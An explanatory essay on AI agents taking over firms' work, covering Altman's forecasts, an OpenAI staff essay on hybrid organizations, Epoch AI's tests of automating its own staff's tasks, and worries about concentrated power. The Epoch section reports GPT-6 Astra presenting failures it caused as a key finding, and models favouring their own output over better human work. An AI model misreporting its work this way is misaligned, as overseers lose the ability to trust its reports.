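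In 2025 Altman conceded that the preference for people might be irrational, and he was looking for ways to speed up the arrival of an AI CEO. In July he said that he shared the preference, and his remark about judgment expressed doubt about AI's ability. He probably still thinks that an AI will someday be able to run OpenAI better than he can, but he no longer sounds keen for OpenAI to try it first.

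## AI agents doing the work of firms

OpenAI has been more specific about AI doing ordinary jobs than about AI doing Altman's job. Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". That October he said OpenAI aimed to automate its own research, with an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet these goals.

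### Interns and coworkers

The forecast for 2025 was about half right. OpenAI released several agents that year, including the coding agent Codex, and programmers adopted them quickly. There is little evidence that agents materially changed the output of companies outside software in 2025, and Altman later conceded that businesses had moved more slowly than he expected. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which large companies can build and manage what it calls "AI coworkers". Much like new hires, these agents get onboarding, access to the company's records and limits on what they may do.

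The deadline for the automated research intern has also passed. Around that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, said it was finally the research intern he had wanted. Brockman went further and said that AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Its writers had early access and found Astra a fully capable AI engineer, but said they weren't qualified to judge the larger claims. Pachocki is not a neutral judge, and "intern" is a lenient standard because people expect to check an intern's work.

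OpenAI also advertises Astra for routine work, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That is quick progress, but the 27% that Astra missed would still matter to a company trusting it with customer records.

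### Beneath, beside and between

The most detailed picture of agents inside a company to come out of OpenAI is *The future of the firm*, an essay by two of its employees, Asirvatham and Mokski. OpenAI published it on its *Intelligence Age* blog on 28 October 2026, but they write in a note at the top that it reflects their views, "not those of OpenAI or our colleagues". The essay draws on economic research and contains no new data, according to a summary by PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum. It is about the hybrid firm, in which people and AI agents both hold places in the chain of command, and it describes three ways for AI to enter the organization chart. Asirvatham and Mokski don't expect any of the three to happen exactly as described, but they think parts of all three will, and that some are happening already.

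In the arrangement they call the Promoting, the human part of the organization chart stays the same, with a "basement" of AI agents added beneath it. At first each worker has one or two agents, which write emails, draft reports and answer Slack messages, and need about as much supervision as an intern. As the models improve, the agents start to coordinate with each other. Eventually each worker acts as the board of directors for a small firm of agents, including AI managers, accountants and lawyers.

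The example is a fictional accountant called Jace. Agents do the spreadsheets, and Jace's job now resembles the one Jace's boss had a few years earlier. The accounting team hasn't shrunk. Other departments have become more productive and need more accounting, and the executives don't know how to handle the data, so they can't use the finance agents without Jace.

This story is appealing for Jace, but the arrangement removes entry-level work. Jace can supervise the agents because of years spent doing spreadsheets by hand, experience that a graduate who starts out managing agents will lack. Asirvatham and Mokski know it can be done because they began managing their own teams of agents at twenty-four, but they did so at OpenAI, which doesn't hire typical graduates.

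In the Interleaving, a manager who already runs human teams also gets an AI team, which reports to her as the others do. The essay's example is Sheila, a vice-president at a furniture company. This requires more capable AI, since it must handle a whole team's work, and managers, rather than workers, introduce it. Human headcount may fall, but the people who stay get broader jobs.

In the Layering, AI goes between the executives and the workers. It has to understand information from the whole organization and have the judgment to act on it. More information reaches the executives, and decisions become more centralized. Of the three, this comes closest to an AI chief executive, even though a person keeps the title. If the chief executive learns about an engineer's work only through the AI, and the engineer learns what the chief executive wants in the same way, neither can easily tell when the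 AI has left something out.

### Harder to build, easier to adopt

The essay's central claim is that AI with a broader scope is harder to build but easier for a company to adopt. A tool that reads invoices is useless until somebody works out which invoices to feed it, who deals with the ones it can't read and where the figures go. The clerk who handles invoices knows all this, so narrow tools tend to spread from the bottom of a company. An AI that could do all of the accounts department's work would work this out itself, as a new accountant would. An executive could then install it without knowing how the department works.

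Outsourcing is decent evidence that broad AI may well be easier to install than narrower tools. Medvi's founder could add doctors and pharmacies to his business because other firms sold them as complete services. But those firms also had licenses and contracts, and he could sue them if they failed. An AI accounts department offers no similar protection unless its seller accepts the liability. Its mistakes are also harder to catch. A clerk will notice when a narrower tool misreads an invoice, but an executive who doesn't understand accounting may not learn of a bad tax decision until the tax authority points it out. Broad AI is therefore harder to trust, and adoption depends in large part on trust.

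### When the jobs survive

Asirvatham and Mokski argue that the Promoting doesn't have to mean layoffs. If AI can do 90% of a job, the worker is left with either a tenth of that job or a different job with goals ten times as large. The better outcome requires that people still add value to production and that consumers want ten times the output.

Even if AI could do everything, people could still add value, because customers may prefer things that people make or insist that a person make the final decision. Altman makes a similar point about doctors and novels. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* that automatic replies on Slack and email changed Altman's mind about entry-level jobs.

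The condition about demand is much harder to meet. If ten accountants become ten times as productive, they can do the work of a hundred. A company that wants three times as much accounting as before needs only three of them, so either seven lose their jobs or all ten work far fewer hours. Jace's team avoids this because the other departments are growing, but they can keep growing only if customers buy more of what the company sells. A furniture company's customers do not want ten times as many sofas. Lower prices would bring in some new buyers, and people would spend part of what they saved on other things, so jobs could appear elsewhere. That may be fine for the economy, but it may not help Jace much. The essay accepts that employment or working hours will fall where demand doesn't keep up.

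### Many small firms and a few giants

Asirvatham and Mokski forecast that workers will have more say over their work, and that many small firms will exist alongside giant AI holding companies. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a company does a job in-house when managing it costs less than finding, hiring and checking an outside supplier. AI could reduce both costs, which allows for both sizes of firm. Companies will shrink where AI mainly reduces the cost of dealing with suppliers, but one owner could run a thousand businesses where it mainly reduces the cost of management.

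Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that the world was about to see its greatest ever boom in people starting smaller businesses, as reported in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. However, the number of companies would be a poor guide to who controls them, because a single holding company could own a thousand two-person subsidiaries, each counted as a small firm.

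### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

All of this assumes that agents can do a whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether they can do its own staff's work. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

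Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as a failing score because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 put so much into one graphic that it was hard to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

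Astra made its worst mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A supervisor would forgive an intern for this and explain the mistake. The error would be much more serious in the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028, which is supposed to work without that supervision.

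The November round covered six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a bad sign for the Layering, where an AI would judge human workers' output and report its verdict to the executives.

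If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's didn't change. A few more gains like Anthropic's would bring many tasks past the threshold for automation. By October, Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect automation to continue this way, one task at a time, which looks much more like the Promoting than like an executive installing an AI department.

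Payroll and invoicing are better defined than Epoch's research, so the results probably understate what AI could do for a haulage firm's office. But the test covers separate tasks and leaves out the coordination between departments that level 5 would probably require.

### A slower economy than Altman expected

Even a model that passed Epoch's test might take years to win customers. Senra asked Altman about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Altman agreed about many software businesses, but not about businesses in general. Gizmodo quotes him as saying, "I think I was wrong about a few things." He had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 arrived in 2023, but he said "the economy just has so much inertia" and people keep buying from the same companies. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

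Altman also blamed the products, saying that AI had all the technology it needed but had not had its "iPhone moment". He said he still sorts through his own inbox, although Codex gives him a better way to do it. This fits the claim that broad AI is easier to adopt. Altman has not broken a 20-year habit even with access to the best tools, while an AI that took over a whole function wouldn't need anyone to change habits. But the inertia he described was partly among customers, who can be just as loyal to a human-run company when an AI-run rival appears.

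The Next Web points out that Altman didn't say how far off his timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks are wrong. His January 2025 forecast about companies' output is an obvious candidate, unlike the 2028 goal, which depends mostly on what OpenAI can build. OpenAI can use an AI researcher itself without first persuading any customers.

### Who would own these organizations

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, places "the Fully Automated Organization" in a history of how OpenAI marketed AGI while it looked for a way to make money. It opens with a 2019 event at which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how the company would earn revenue. Altman answered that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to produce a return for investors. Under that plan, investors would be the first to benefit, and the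 natural buyers of AI that does an organization's work are the employers who now pay people to do it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader worry that people could lose most of their influence without any AI rebelling. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A company that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to keep them content, and a state that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, since a rival might otherwise get ahead. People would still have votes and property, so the argument depends on those weakening too as AI-run institutions gain wealth and shape the rules. The argument is most convincing for people who live on their wages and own very little.

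Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* gives reasons to doubt that a company run by people could compete with an automated one, even if AI were no cleverer than people. An automated firm could run a thousand copies of its best manager, each with everything the original had learned. It could also copy a whole team that worked well, while human companies lose know-how whenever somebody leaves. This would be a huge advantage in translation or software but a small one in a bakery. Altman told Senra that some businesses will become harder to compete with because they have nothing to do with AI, and that people will care more about things like sports teams. He is probably right, though most office work has little in common with those businesses.

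Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, writes in his own name that political power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that automation may end that need. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says, "No one company or oligopoly should determine or control the economy."

### Altman's reply

Altman said much the same to Senra, naming two dangers: people could lose control of AI, and power could become too centralized in one company, model or person. He said the right approach was to want "people deeply in control of the future". He mocked an offer he thinks some in the field are making, in which the public gets cured diseases and cheap goods while a few people make all the decisions. Business Insider and SiliconANGLE interpreted this as a dig at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Altman also wants OpenAI to be a platform that doesn't compete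 with its customers. In an interview in the autumn, he argued against having a single superintelligence. Michael Parekh discusses that interview in his newsletter under the heading of a "trillion AIs".

Whether this answers the worry depends on whose control is at stake. If the owner of an insurance brokerage with 40 employees replaced 36 of them with agents rented from OpenAI, she could still set the firm's direction and switch to another supplier. In October 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together at the top of Epoch's index, and Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, only six or seven months behind on cybersecurity. With that much competition, OpenAI couldn't easily dictate terms to her. If one company pulled far ahead, it could raise its prices until it took most of her profit, even if it never sold insurance itself.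 Having a trillion AIs in the world wouldn't prevent this if they all ran on that company's computers.

Altman's reply offers the 36 former employees very little. They had some influence over the brokerage because it needed them, and now it doesn't. He has said that he wants people to be in control, but not how people without a company or a job would exercise that control. Ball comes closer to a mechanism by proposing that any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders' property or safety should be traceable to a responsible human or a "human-controlled organization". That would help people harmed by an AI find out whom to sue, but a giant holding company with a single human owner would easily pass the test.
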